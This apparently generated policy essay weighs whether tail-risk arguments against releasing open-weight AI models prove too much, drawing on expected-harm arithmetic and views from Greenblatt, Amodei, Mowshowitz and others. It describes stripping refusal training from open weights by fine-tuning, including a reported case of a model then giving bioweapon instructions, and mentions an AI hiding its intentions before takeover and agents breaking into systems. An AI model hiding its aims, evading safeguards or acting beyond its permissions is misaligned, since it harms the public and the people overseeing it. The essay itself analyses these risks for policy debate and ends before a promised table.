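# Do Catastrophic-Risk Arguments Against Openly Releasing AI Models Prove Too Much?

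## Open release, tail risk and the charge of proving too much

A large AI model is mostly a long list of numbers, called weights, whose values are set during training. Anyone with the weights and a sufficiently powerful computer can run the model. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their strongest models on servers they control, and customers send requests through a website, app or programming interface. Other developers have published the weights of their models, including Meta with Llama and the Chinese company DeepSeek with R1. A model has open weights if anyone can download, run and modify it. Companies often call such models "open source", but this is a loose use of the term because most developers don't release the training code or data.

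Some people hold that certain powerful AI models should never be released openly, because there is a small chance that a release would contribute to a catastrophe such as an engineered pandemic. Critics reply that microbiology textbooks, search engines and scientific journals carry the same small chance, so the same reasoning would justify withholding them too. Since almost nobody wants to do that, the critics conclude that something in the reasoning must be wrong.

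### What a release changes

Few people in this dispute deny that open release does a lot of good. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), so most universities and small companies cannot afford to train one. With published weights, they can adapt a model to a minority language or to medical notes, and run it on their own machines without sending private records to anyone else.

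The risks of open models come from the same features as their benefits. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) lists five properties that set open models apart: broader access, easier customisation, the ability to run locally, no way to withdraw access, and weak monitoring.

Withdrawing an openly released model fails because its files are easy to copy. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take a model down, which stops many casual users, but anyone who already has the files can keep them or post them elsewhere. Meta tried to limit its first LLaMA model to approved users in early 2023, but people were soon sharing the weights on peer-to-peer networks. Faults also stay in circulation, because a developer who finds one after release can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it.

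A developer cannot monitor how people use an openly released model on their own computers. When a company runs a model on its own servers, it can screen requests for signs of weapons work and close accounts. Kapoor and colleagues point out an intermediate case, in which commercial services host open models. These services know which models their customers run and could help with some monitoring.

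Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but this training works by adjusting the weights, and anyone who holds the weights can adjust them again. They usually do this by fine-tuning, a short round of further training on chosen examples. Closed models are not immune, since some developers let customers fine-tune them through an interface. Developers have started to try sturdier defences, such as removing dangerous material from the training data so that there is less to unlock. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that this can resist harmful fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training, possibly while weakening some useful abilities. But according to a summary in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), MIT Technology Review reported in October 2026 that a recent preprint had found no current method able to withstand every tampering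 attack. For now, it seems prudent to assume that a determined user can unlock most of an open model's capabilities.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the misuse of open models as a problem that countries share, because it crosses borders.

### Tail risk, expected harm and what a release adds

A tail risk is the risk of a very unlikely but extremely harmful outcome. The name comes from the thin ends, or tails, of a probability curve. To compare such a risk with everyday harms, analysts usually compute expected harm by multiplying the probability of each possible harm by its size and adding up the results. The following example uses an imaginary release, with figures invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

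| Outcome | Probability | Deaths | Probability × deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| No serious misuse | 0.8999 | 0 | 0 |
| Cyberattack on a hospital | 0.1 | 10 | 1 |
| Engineered pandemic | 0.0001 | 10,000,000 | 1,000 |

The expected harm is 1,001 deaths, and the pandemic accounts for 1,000 of them despite its probability of only 0.0001. Ignoring the last row because it is improbable would mean ignoring nearly all of the expected deaths. But nobody has a way to measure that probability. If the analyst had written 0.00001, the total would have been 101, and no record of past releases could show which probability was closer to the truth.

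The table also leaves out what would have happened without the release. Marginal risk is the risk a release adds to the risk from existing tools, such as web search. Suppose the probability of the same pandemic by other routes is already 0.00008, and the release raises the total to 0.0001. The release then adds 0.00002, or 200 expected deaths, and the other 800 would be expected without it. Kapoor and colleagues proposed a six-step framework for estimating marginal risk, and judged the research available in early 2024 insufficient to determine it for most kinds of misuse.

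The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that small marginal risks compound. If each of ten successive releases raises the existing risk by a tenth, each increase looks modest, but the risk ends up about 2.6 times as large as it began. The choice of baseline therefore matters a lot. A new model may add little risk compared with last month's open models but a good deal compared with the web search of 2020, so two people who agree on every fact can reach opposite verdicts because they chose different baselines.

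Uplift is narrower than marginal risk, and experimenters can measure it directly. It is the improvement in a person's ability to do a task with an AI model, compared with a stated alternative. If 30 in 100 novices complete a laboratory exercise using web search, and 40 in 100 complete it using web search and a model, the uplift over web search is ten percentage points. It would probably be larger compared with a group that had no tools, so an uplift figure means little without the comparison. Estimating marginal risk from uplift also requires guessing how many people would attempt an attack, whether the exercise resembles the hard parts of a real attack, and what defences an attacker would meet later.

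### How an argument can prove too much

An argument proves too much when its reasoning leads to a plainly false conclusion as well as the intended one. Premises that entail a false conclusion cannot all be true, so the argument fails. Its intended conclusion may still be true, but it needs other support. The blogger Alexander (2013), in *Proving Too Much*, admitted that the name is confusing, since people use it both for the fallacy of having such an argument and for the legitimate technique of pointing it out.

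The classic example of an argument charged with proving too much is Anselm's eleventh-century argument for the existence of God. Anselm, a monk, defined God as the being than which nothing greater can be conceived. Such a being exists at least in the mind. But existing in reality is greater than existing in the mind alone, so if God existed only in the mind, one could conceive of something greater, which contradicts the definition. God must therefore exist in reality. Gaunilo, another monk of the time, replaced God with the Lost Island, an island than which no greater island can be conceived. The same steps then lead to the absurd conclusion that this island must exist.

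Speaks (2005) explains in *Gaunilo's reply to Anselm* that the parody leaves work for both sides. A reader it convinces knows that Anselm's argument goes wrong somewhere, but not where. Bertrand Russell, cited on this point in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ontological Arguments*, observed that it is much easier to feel sure such arguments are no good than to say exactly what is wrong with them. Anselm's defender has to find a premise that is true of God but false of the island, since the two arguments have identical steps. One candidate is the premise that the idea of such a thing makes sense, which would fail for a greatest possible island because one more beach would always improve it.

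A defender can also accept the supposedly absurd conclusion. As Gwern explains in *One Man's Modus Ponens*, one person may follow an argument to its conclusion while another rejects the conclusion and therefore one of the premises. Which response is reasonable depends on whether the premises are more certain than the denial of the conclusion. Nobody believes in the Lost Island, so Gaunilo had a strong case that the argument proved too much, but the charge is weaker when the conclusion is disputed.

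The case against releasing a powerful model, reduced to its bones, looks like this:

1. Releasing this model adds a small probability of a catastrophe.
2. The catastrophe would be so large that even this small probability outweighs the benefits of release.
3. Nobody should take an action whose expected harm outweighs its expected benefits.
4. So nobody should release this model.

Critics substitute "publishing this microbiology textbook" for "releasing this model" and ask what has changed. They are making a parity argument, which claims that two cases are alike in the relevant respects, so a verdict on one must hold for the other. *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, applies the same test to the evidence needed for restrictions, arguing that nobody would accept limits on speech, groceries, electricity or the web without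 specific and compelling evidence of harm.

The substitution is less clean than Gaunilo's, however, because steps 1 and 2 are factual claims about a particular thing and could be true of a model but false of a textbook. Only step 3 is general. The charge therefore succeeds if the textbook's numbers lead to the same conclusion. It also succeeds if the advocate of restriction supports steps 1 and 2 with reasoning loose enough to fit almost anything, such as "we cannot rule it out". Mizrahi, in *On Proving Too Much*, distinguishes at least three meanings of the charge and asks people who make it to know which one they intend. That is good advice in this debate, because an objection to the rule in step 3 and an objection to sloppy evidence for step 1 call for different replies.

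### The letter of 24 July 2026

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American systems at a fraction of the cost. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reported that the Trump administration was considering action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories. On 24 July a group of technology companies responded with an open letter, which Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) gives in full.

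In *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, Constantin (2026) counted 25 initial signatories. They included Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, but not OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. OpenAI and Google signed over the following weekend. By 3 August more than 270 companies and organisations had joined, including Amazon, IBM, Hugging Face, Mistral, Mozilla and the Linux Foundation. That left Anthropic as the only leading American AI laboratory to refuse, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

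Most of the letter is about the economic benefits of cheaper access, more competition, and less dependence on a single supplier. On safety, the signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", that a released model is beyond its developer's control, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They reject prohibition as the response, arguing that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability, and that many outside researchers will find more flaws than one company can. They add that closed models can also fail unseen or suffer a breach, and that if there were only a handful, each would be a single point of failure. They ask for "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms" and warn against premature restrictions.

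Some of the letter's claims have support. Newsroom America reported that Hugging Face had to use an open model to analyse a break-in by OpenAI's agents that July, because questions about the incident set off the closed models' security filters. The worry about breaches is also plausible, though the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of stolen model weights as of December 2025. But the letter discusses attack and defence only in cybersecurity, and does not mention biological weapons, the usual example in arguments about catastrophe. The standard of demonstrated harm is also poorly suited to tail risks, because the harm of a pandemic is demonstrated only once it has begun, and by then nobody can recall the weights. Demonstrated capability would be a more workable test, and the letter does endorse rigorous evaluation.

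Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on the company's website on 27 July that Anthropic had never advocated a ban and wanted mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The next day, more than a thousand employees of AI companies, including Amodei, asked the US government to support international work on tools to pace increasingly automated AI development. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) recounts this sequence of events.

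Much of the public argument was about motives. David Sacks, an AI adviser to the White House, accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its business, while Shepard (2026), in Fortune, pointed out that wider use of open models could raise sales of chips from firms like Nvidia. Both suspicions may be fair, but neither affects whether the arguments are sound. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), policymakers in Washington debated a ban and decided against it. The dispute continued, and in late September Anthropic published a report arguing that GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, poses a major risk of cyberattacks.

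### What divides the sides

With a blanket ban off the table, the live disagreement is about particular models, and it comes down to three questions.

Step 1 of the argument depends on how much AI adds to existing sources. If a model only repeats what a patient reader could find in a library, the step fails, or holds only for a probability too small to matter. The comparison with a textbook is weaker if the model guides a novice past the points where novices usually fail.

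In an expected-harm calculation, even a one-in-a-million chance can carry great weight if the loss is big enough. Critics compare this to Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a tiny probability of a vast payoff determines the choice of someone who maximises expected value. Even people who accept expected-value reasoning may doubt that anyone knows the probabilities well enough to apply it.

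A rule strict enough to block a dangerous model might also block a virology paper, a search engine or next year's ordinary laptop software. Those who want to withhold some model weights need a rule that separates dangerous models from these other cases for a reason they could have stated in advance.

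## The case for withholding weights because of rare catastrophes

People who want to keep some model weights private make at least three arguments, which start from different premises. An objection that defeats one may not defeat the others.

The cost-benefit version opposes a release when the expected harm is larger than the expected benefit. Its proponents have to estimate how likely a catastrophe is, how bad it would be, and what the world loses if the weights stay private. They also have to support the release if their estimates change and the expected benefit becomes larger.

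The ruin version of the argument holds that no benefit can justify a real chance of an outcome such as human extinction, because that outcome would end all future benefits too. A gamble with a 1% chance of total loss may look acceptable once, but someone who takes it a hundred times has only a 37% chance of surviving. The difficulty is deciding what counts as a real chance. Almost any action carries some conceivable chance of disaster, so the rule needs a threshold below which a chance is ignored.

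Supporters of the testing version argue that nobody should release a sufficiently capable model until someone has checked it for dangerous abilities, such as guiding a novice through making a virus. This version includes no prediction about pandemics. Its supporters need a test that detects such abilities if the model has them, and they need to decide which results should block release.

### An early policy statement

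Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) made an early policy argument of the cost-benefit kind in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*. A foundation model is a general-purpose model that other people can adapt to many tasks. Seger and colleagues concluded that some highly capable models of the near future would be too risky to release openly, "at least initially". They thought the models that existed in 2023 arguably fell short of the level of ability needed for the most extreme risks, and that open-sourcing had brought substantial net benefits until then. They also accepted that a model too dangerous to release at first might become safe to release later, once society had better defences.

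Publishing the code of ordinary software usually helps defenders more than attackers. Attackers can often find flaws for themselves, so publication helps them little, while a patch usually fixes the whole problem and reaches users through automatic updates. Drawing on earlier work by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, Seger and colleagues argued that these conditions weaken as AI models become more capable. Researchers often cannot locate the source of a model's bad behaviour, and their fixes tend to be partial. Users may also refuse a safety update because it often removes a capability the model had before. Seger and colleagues called this conclusion tentative and expected the balance to vary from model to model.

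Published weights also spare an attacker the largest expense, which is training the model. Seger and colleagues estimated that the biggest Llama 2 model cost between $1.7 million and $3.4 million to train, but only 0.2 to 6 cents to run on a 750-word prompt. Many attackers who couldn't afford to train such a model could therefore easily afford to use it, and they may need only a few good answers.

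Seger and colleagues stressed that a release cannot be undone. They argue that this makes errors more harmful, but that it is one drawback among several and does not override the benefits.

They also asked how much of the benefit could be kept without a full release. A developer can let chosen auditors download a model, give researchers deeper access through an interface, or release a model in stages and watch how people use it. If these arrangements supply most of the benefit, even a modest risk could justify withholding the weights. One drawback is that the developer, or an appointed body, then decides who gets access.

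### Greenblatt's estimate of the death toll

Seger and colleagues argued qualitatively. By 2025 the abilities they worried about looked close enough that others tried to estimate the risk numerically. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 and said it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic treats that level of help as a capability threshold, a stated level of dangerous ability at which it requires stronger safeguards.

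In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, the AI safety researcher Greenblatt (2025) estimated that if developers released models past this threshold with open weights, about 100,000 people a year would die in expectation. He was mainly concerned with biological weapons.

He started from COVID-19, which he took to have killed around 30 million people. He thought open models at this level would raise the yearly chance of such a pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1%". With exactly 0.1%, the sum is:

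0.001 × 30,000,000 = 30,000 expected deaths a year

A higher probability could account for the other 70,000, but it would have to be about 0.33%, which is hard to call only "somewhat more". Greenblatt also pointed to the size of the disaster. Pandemic deaths are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few extreme events account for much of the total, so the average toll is well above the typical one. He added that a well-publicised attack could inspire imitators, as mass shootings have in the United States.

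He did not put separate numbers on these additions, but an invented example shows how they could affect the estimate. Suppose nine in ten such pandemics kill 30 million people and one in ten kills 500 million. The average is then 77 million deaths, so a 0.13% yearly chance of such a pandemic gives about 100,000 expected deaths a year. The table compares this result with the simpler calculations and converts each to dollars using Greenblatt's range of $1 million to $10 million per life, which is meant to cover a pandemic's wider economic damage.

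| Added chance per year | Average deaths | Expected deaths per year | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 30 million | 30,000 | $30 billion to $300 billion |
| 0.13% | 77 million | 100,000 | $100 billion to $1 trillion |
| 0.33% | 30 million | 100,000 | $100 billion to $1 trillion |

Open release would have to raise economic output by around 0.1% to 1% more than closed release of the same models would for its ordinary benefits to cover a cost of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Greenblatt doubted that it would. With 30,000 deaths, the required increase falls to between 0.03% and 0.3%, which a supporter of open models might think achievable. More than two thirds of the estimate therefore comes from its least explained part.

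The 100,000 deaths are the difference between two imagined worlds, one where developers release models of this kind openly and one where nobody does and closed models have good safeguards against weapons work. The figure therefore measures the harm from the whole practice of open release rather than from a single release. Once several such models are on the internet, releasing one more of similar ability probably adds much less harm.

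Greenblatt called the estimate quite uncertain, mainly because it depends on how many bioterrorists are even slightly competent. One reader objected that terrorists already have cheap ways to do enormous damage and hardly ever use them. Greenblatt agreed that the shortage of attackers greatly lowers the risk, but he doubted that anyone could rule out a handful of semi-competent attempts, which would be enough for a probability as low as his.

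Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, reached a lower total from quite different inputs. His model covers individuals or very small groups who engineer a virus. He starts with the number of people who have relevant training and estimates how many of them could make a virus, would try in a given year and would escape detection. He then estimates how often an attack would grow into an epidemic and how many people would die.

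Righetti estimated the effect of AI systems that enable an extra 10 in every 100 science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and that also help plan an attack. Without further safeguards, the yearly chance of an epidemic from such an attack would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. Expected deaths would rise by about 12,000 a year, at a cost of around $100 billion.

Righetti estimates an increase in probability more than eight times the 0.1% that Greenblatt uses, but about an eighth as many extra deaths. Much of the difference comes from the assumed size of the event. Righetti's central estimate for an epidemic is 2.5 million deaths, and he leaves out attacks by states. His 90% range for yearly deaths with AI help is 1,200 to 305,000, which includes Greenblatt's figure.

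Specialists' forecasts are similar. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models gained certain abilities. Neither the survey figure nor Righetti's isolates the effect of open weights, so they cannot confirm Greenblatt's estimate, but they suggest that an added chance of 0.1 percentage points is not far-fetched.

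### Why the estimate did not lead to a ban

On the direct costs alone, Greenblatt thought that releasing such models would do more harm than good. He still concluded that release was probably net positive, because he weighed the pandemic risk against a larger tail risk, that AI systems eventually take over from humans. He put the chance of takeover at roughly 30%, and expected deaths from takeover and other causes at perhaps 20% of humanity. He thought open weights reduce this danger by helping safety researchers outside the big companies, who can retrain an open model however they like, study versions that never refuse, and examine its internal workings. Open models also make the public more aware of what AI can do.

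Greenblatt did not publish a calculation for this benefit, but its scale is easy to estimate. An expected loss of a fifth of humanity is about 1.6 billion lives. If open release lowered that loss by one part in 16,000, it would save 100,000 lives, equal to a year of deaths under the pandemic estimate. Nobody could measure an effect that small, and open release might increase the loss instead. Greenblatt acknowledged that open weights might help outsiders build more powerful AI systems, which he thought was probably bad. A commenter on his post argued that safety researchers had barely used the weights of DeepSeek's largest models and mostly worked with small models, which become dangerous later than large ones.

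Despite his conclusion, Greenblatt would not campaign for such releases, which he described as "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain reduction in a future risk. He thought a company would be acting aggressively if it released such a model without a decision by an impartial and legitimate body such as a citizens' assembly. But he advised people who worry most about AI takeover not to campaign against these releases either. He thought the releases probably reduce that risk, and that a fight with supporters of open models would be politically damaging.

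He wanted them to press companies to keep their safety promises and be honest about what their models can do. He also favoured removing virology from training data, which he guessed might cut the risk by half or two thirds. He thought firms that make DNA could eliminate most of the risk at this level of ability by screening orders better.

This verdict depended on how capable the models were. Greenblatt expected open release to become harmful once models could substantially speed up AI research, perhaps making algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast, or could copy themselves and survive without human help. He was less certain about models that could speed up the invention of new biological weapons, but thought releasing them would probably be harmful too. He also thought the benefits of open release would shrink if AI companies gave outside safety researchers better access to closed models.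 His 2025 conclusion therefore does not automatically apply to the stronger open models of 2026.

A tail-risk estimate does not by itself justify a ban, then, even for someone who accepts the estimate and weighs only costs and benefits. The blogger Scott Alexander also declined to campaign for a ban, for different reasons, in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, published in August 2026. He expects open models to cause real harm. But he thinks governments rarely act before a disaster and usually overreact after one, so campaigners should save their effort for dangers that give no warning. He counts a takeover by a superintelligent AI among these, because the AI would hide its intentions until it was ready. A wave of damaging hacks, however, would provoke a response long before the internet collapsed.

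Alexander thinks bioterrorism is closer to hacking. Most attempts have failed, and he expects AI to make attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. An early attack with a few victims would then lead to a ban. He concedes that attempts are rare and AI progress is fast, so this early attack might never happen. A contagious virus makes the problem worse, since the first successful attack could cause a pandemic.

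### Mowshowitz and the ruin version

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter about AI, takes a harder line. He headed one section of *AI #179 Part 2* "Open Weights Frontier Models Are Unsafe And Nothing Can Fix This". He argues that they are unsafe because anyone can strip the safety training from published weights. He presents this as a fact about the technology and allows that people may disagree about whether open release is still worth doing. He accepts openness below some level of ability, which he admits has turned out to be higher than he expected. But he rejects any open release of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at nearly all intellectual work, and believes that nobody can favour it and also be on humanity's side.

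Mowshowitz defends this line because he expects that, if anyone can run an extremely capable system without restrictions, either humans will lose control of AI or governments will keep control by watching everybody closely, which at worst means dictatorship. He thinks people would stay much freer if the developer never released the model. Cheaper software would not make up for either outcome, so his argument is closer to the ruin version than those of Seger and colleagues or Greenblatt.

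In *On Kimi K3*, written shortly before Moonshot was due to publish the model's weights, Mowshowitz estimated a 10% chance that people would regret the release and about a 2% chance that it would prove a rather serious mistake. His median forecast was a modest increase in ordinary trouble. He opposed the ban on Chinese open models that the Trump administration was then considering, but he was a little concerned that nobody seemed to be running standard tests of open models' biological abilities.

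His 2% is twenty times the 0.1% in Greenblatt's calculation, though a serious mistake could be far less harmful than a pandemic. So even the firmest critic of open weights in this group was not relying on a minuscule probability for current models.

The ruin version is harder to apply to current models. The world recovered from COVID-19, so most of the disasters in the bioweapons estimates are not ruin in the strict sense. A supporter of the rule has to show that extinction or a permanent loss of control is a real possibility for the model in question. The fact that nobody can recall the weights does not show this, because a permanent release may do only temporary harm. And if every imaginable path to extinction counts as a real possibility, the rule forbids nearly everything. The comparison with Pascal's mugging therefore threatens this version most.

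### Amodei and the testing version

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Dario Amodei compared advanced AI models to aircraft, which regulators inspect before they may carry passengers. He proposed that, before release, qualified outside testers examine every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. They would look for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that posed unacceptable risks in one of these areas, but could not use this power for any other purpose. Amodei added that AI might later come to resemble weapons-grade nuclear material more than aircraft, and that stricter rules might then be necessary, so his position could become something like the ruin version.

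Amodei's July statement on Anthropic's website applied the same approach to open weights. He denied that the company wanted a ban and called open models without dangerous abilities a public good. He argued that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese open models would do nothing about misuse, because the terrorists and criminals who might misuse them are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He wrote that open models may be riskier than closed ones, but that testing should establish whether they are. The tests would have to be global to work, and he thought China might agree to limited cooperation because it too has an interest in preventing biological attacks.

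He disagreed with the open letter mainly over its claim that broad access favours defenders. He thought it at least as likely to favour attackers, and gave an example from biology. A sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials. Defence against the same virus would take years even in the best case, as it did under Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up COVID-19 vaccines. He offered this as a worry and asked for rigorous testing to settle it. Tests of a model can settle only part of his question, because they can show whether it is able to help make a weapon but not how fast a country could produce and distribute a vaccine.

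Critics cannot easily say that this version would condemn all knowledge, because it rules out nothing in advance. They can still ask why it covers AI models and not textbooks, and what result should count as a failure. The same test can also restrict open models more than closed ones. If a closed model turns out to be dangerous, its developer can add filters, monitor customers and release it anyway, but the developer of an open model cannot rely on those measures. Unless someone finds a safeguard that survives tampering, a mandatory test backed by a power to block release would in practice prohibit open weights above some level of ability.

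Amodei did not say what should happen then. He pointed to research on training methods that might make open models safer. *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026) reports that he wrote in August that good rules could "leave room for open-weights models" while dealing with their particular risks. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander called the July statement ambiguous, since the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. Mowshowitz was blunter when he discussed a bill in Congress. He told critics who saw the bill as a threat to open models that a law cannot both guarantee that anyone may upload any open model they like and deal with catastrophic risks.

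## The objection that the same reasoning would ban textbooks and search engines

To see whether the case against release would also condemn ordinary knowledge, it helps to write it out with a blank, X, where the model would go:

1. Publishing X raises the chance of a catastrophe by some amount.
2. The losses in that catastrophe would be vast.
3. Nobody can undo the publication of X.
4. Nobody should publish anything that fits lines 1 to 3.
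5. So nobody should publish X.

This argument is cruder than any that Seger and colleagues or Greenblatt made, because it ignores both the benefits of X and how much X raises the risk. But someone who says only that a model might help a terrorist and that nobody can recall the weights is making this argument.

A virology textbook fits the first three lines. It explains how viruses infect cells and how laboratories grow them, which presumably helps a would-be attacker a little, and the publisher cannot recall the copies already sold. A published genome fits even better, because it is a string of letters that people can copy as freely as a file of weights. Scientists have already published the genome of smallpox.

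Critics of restrictions on open weights have a better parallel in the book or the genome than in the search engine. The company that runs a search engine can filter the results or switch it off, so it resembles a closed model more than an open one, and line 3 holds only for what users have already learned.

### Computers, pens and electric motors

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, made a general version of this objection in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). Computers and pens are general-purpose devices, so nobody can guarantee that a buyer will do no harm with one. Howard argued that AI models are also general-purpose, so the only way to guarantee that nobody misuses one is to keep the full model from the public and offer a narrow service instead, which he feared would concentrate power. Society does not restrict other general-purpose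 tools this way. Anyone may build a computer or make paper, and the maker does not get into trouble if a customer uses it to commit a crime.

Howard wanted governments to regulate the use of models, especially in risky fields such as medicine, but not their development. He reasoned that a model is a mathematical function that does nothing until someone uses it. He also suggested protecting sensitive equipment. If a benchtop DNA printer could produce a dangerous pathogen, securing every such printer would be a big job, but a smaller and less invasive one than restricting all the world's computers. He expected AI to help find these weak points, since a model would have to identify one before it could exploit it.

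His argument works against anyone who demands a guarantee of safety, because pens would fail that test. But Seger and colleagues asked whether the risks of a release outweigh its benefits, and a pen's benefits easily outweigh its risks. Punishing misuse afterwards is also a poor remedy for a pandemic, since no culprit could pay for the damage. Securing DNA printers avoids this weakness because it works before an attack.

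The AI researcher Andrew Ng compared AI models with electric motors in *Blenders Versus Bombs*, an article opposing a California AI safety bill called SB 1047. He argued that examining a motor cannot show whether a blender is safe, and that nobody knows how to build a motor that cannot cause harm. He concluded that regulators should judge applications instead, and could ban some, such as certain munitions. He added that models, like motors, have vastly more beneficial uses than harmful ones. But one terrible use can outweigh many mildly helpful ones. Users of open weights also build their own applications in private, so a regulator has to find an application before banning it.

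### What people can already find online

At a closed Senate meeting in September 2023, Tristan Harris, a co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, said that his team had stripped the safety controls from Meta's Llama 2 with $800 and a few hours of work, and that the model had then given them instructions for developing a biological weapon. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, retorted that anyone could find that information on the internet, according to a Press Herald report citing two unnamed people familiar with the meeting.

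Harris described what the model could produce, while Zuckerberg was talking about how much it added to what was already online. Llama 2 added little if the same instructions were easy to find online, but a novice may not find the right page, recognise it among the wrong ones or understand it. Measuring how much more the model helped than web search would have settled the matter, but neither man offered a measurement.

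*AI Biorisk*, an early article in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, argued that we should expect little difference because language models learn from internet data, so a model on its own should not produce scientific insights that nobody had before. But a model could still help its user without producing new insights. Biology teachers also learned most of what they know from published sources, and students still benefit from asking them questions. The premise has also become less plausible. In August 2026, Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) listed the creation of new viruses among the things AI had done.

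Zuckerberg's position has changed. In July 2025 he wrote that Meta would need to be "careful about what we choose to open-source", as Nolan (2025) reported in Fortune. In August 2026 he said Meta would resume releasing open models, and explained why in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. He did not repeat the comparison with the internet. He pointed out that people had been able to synthesise harmful compounds for decades but had rarely caused a serious problem, perhaps because there is less money in it than in cybercrime. He admitted that there are few precedents for judging the risk, and said society should change its strategy if harmful examples began to appear.

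He also thought governments could control physical materials more easily than the spread of knowledge, and he wanted them to approve new treatments faster. His main argument for wide access is now that it prevents any company or government from becoming too powerful. He told Axios that this danger worried him more than any of the specific risks others discuss.

People had textbooks and search engines for much of the decades that passed without a major attack, so that record is good evidence about the risk from them. It is weaker evidence about a tool that might let people do work they could not do before.

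### An audit of the evidence

*Propaganda or Science*, a 2023 essay by the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn, asked whether there was any evidence of such a change. 1a3orn followed up every citation about biological risk in the paper by Seger and colleagues, and judged the sources by two principles. There should be evidence that a model provides information people cannot easily get elsewhere (the principle of substitution), and that lack of this information is a significant obstacle to making a weapon (the blocker principle). For example, the main obstacle to building an atomic bomb is getting refined uranium, so governments can control uranium without restricting physics textbooks.

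None of the sources passed. Some described chemistry assistants built around GPT-4, including one with 17 specialised tools designed by human experts. 1a3orn thought that anyone able to build such a system probably did not need the model. Anthropic's evidence was more relevant. After biosecurity experts spent over 150 hours testing its models, the company concluded that models without safeguards could help an attacker more than the internet alone, an effect it called "likely small today, but growing relatively fast". But it did not publish the data, so outsiders could not check the conclusion. Many of the other citations led back to one experiment, which had no control group.

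1a3orn also examined a newer paper whose authors had anticipated the substitution objection. They replied that people use models even for information available elsewhere, because models make it quicker to find and easier to understand, and that this ease affects what people try to do. 1a3orn imagined a world where good internet search arrived only in 2020, and rewrote their reply with "Google search" in place of language models and print journals in place of the internet. The new passage was just as plausible as the original, but hardly anyone would take it as a reason to outlaw search engines. The parity argument is strong because it keeps nearly all of the original wording. To answer it, a supporter of restrictions has to show how much easier a model makes the work, since search engines also make it somewhat easier.

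1a3orn was less fair about what Seger and colleagues wanted, describing their paper as an argument for banning powerful open models when, as readers pointed out, it proposed no ban on existing ones. We also can't infer much about later models from a lack of evidence about those of 2023. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024) made this point in advice to an American government agency. It agreed that the relevant risk is the risk beyond that from the internet and existing biology software, but called the current abilities of open models a poor proxy for future ones.

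The blocker principle also needs care, because an attacker has to get through every stage of making a weapon, so the chances of success at each stage multiply. 1a3orn reasoned that if lack of knowledge is only 0.1% of the difficulty, a model can remove only 0.1% of the difficulty. That would be right if the parts of the difficulty added up. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1 in 10 would-be attackers can work out what to do, and that 1 in 1,000 of those can do the laboratory work. The overall chance of success is 1 in 10,000. A model that gives every would-be attacker the knowledge raises it to 1 in 1,000, ten times as high, even though the laboratory work is still by far the harder stage. If 9 in 10 already had the knowledge, the same model would raise the chance by only a ninth. The model's effect depends on how many would-be attackers fail for lack of knowledge, and how many of those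 could manage the rest.

1a3orn also argued that the benefits should be counted. The 2001 anthrax attacks killed five people, so if open models sped up cures for several cancers, the gain could easily outweigh even a hundred such attacks. A reader objected that the anthrax attacks were the wrong comparison, because an engineered pandemic could be as bad as COVID-19 or far worse. The reader also suspected that a model good enough to help cure cancer would probably help bioterrorists too.

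Another commenter, who favoured open models, accepted that AI would become useful for making biological weapons, but argued that electric lighting, computers and paper are useful for that too. It would be unreasonable, in the commenter's view, to ban paper because a bioweapons laboratory could use it for notebooks. The commenter asked for evidence that AI helps more with biological weapons than with things in general.

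If a tool increases all the good and all the harm that people do by 10%, and the good was greater to begin with, the world gains overall. But the same 10% may not help attackers and defenders equally. Someone replied that the better question was whether a type of model helps bioterrorists more than it helps the people defending against them. Even a very general tool could help bioterrorists more if Amodei is right about how slowly vaccines arrive.

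### Six steps for measuring what a release adds

The framework from Kapoor and colleagues provides a procedure for comparing open models with existing tools. An analyst identifies a threat, including who would carry it out and how, and then describes the risk and defences that exist without open models. Next, the analyst looks for evidence of what risk open models add, considers how easily society could defend against that added risk, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues worked through two cases in early 2024, which the following table summarises.

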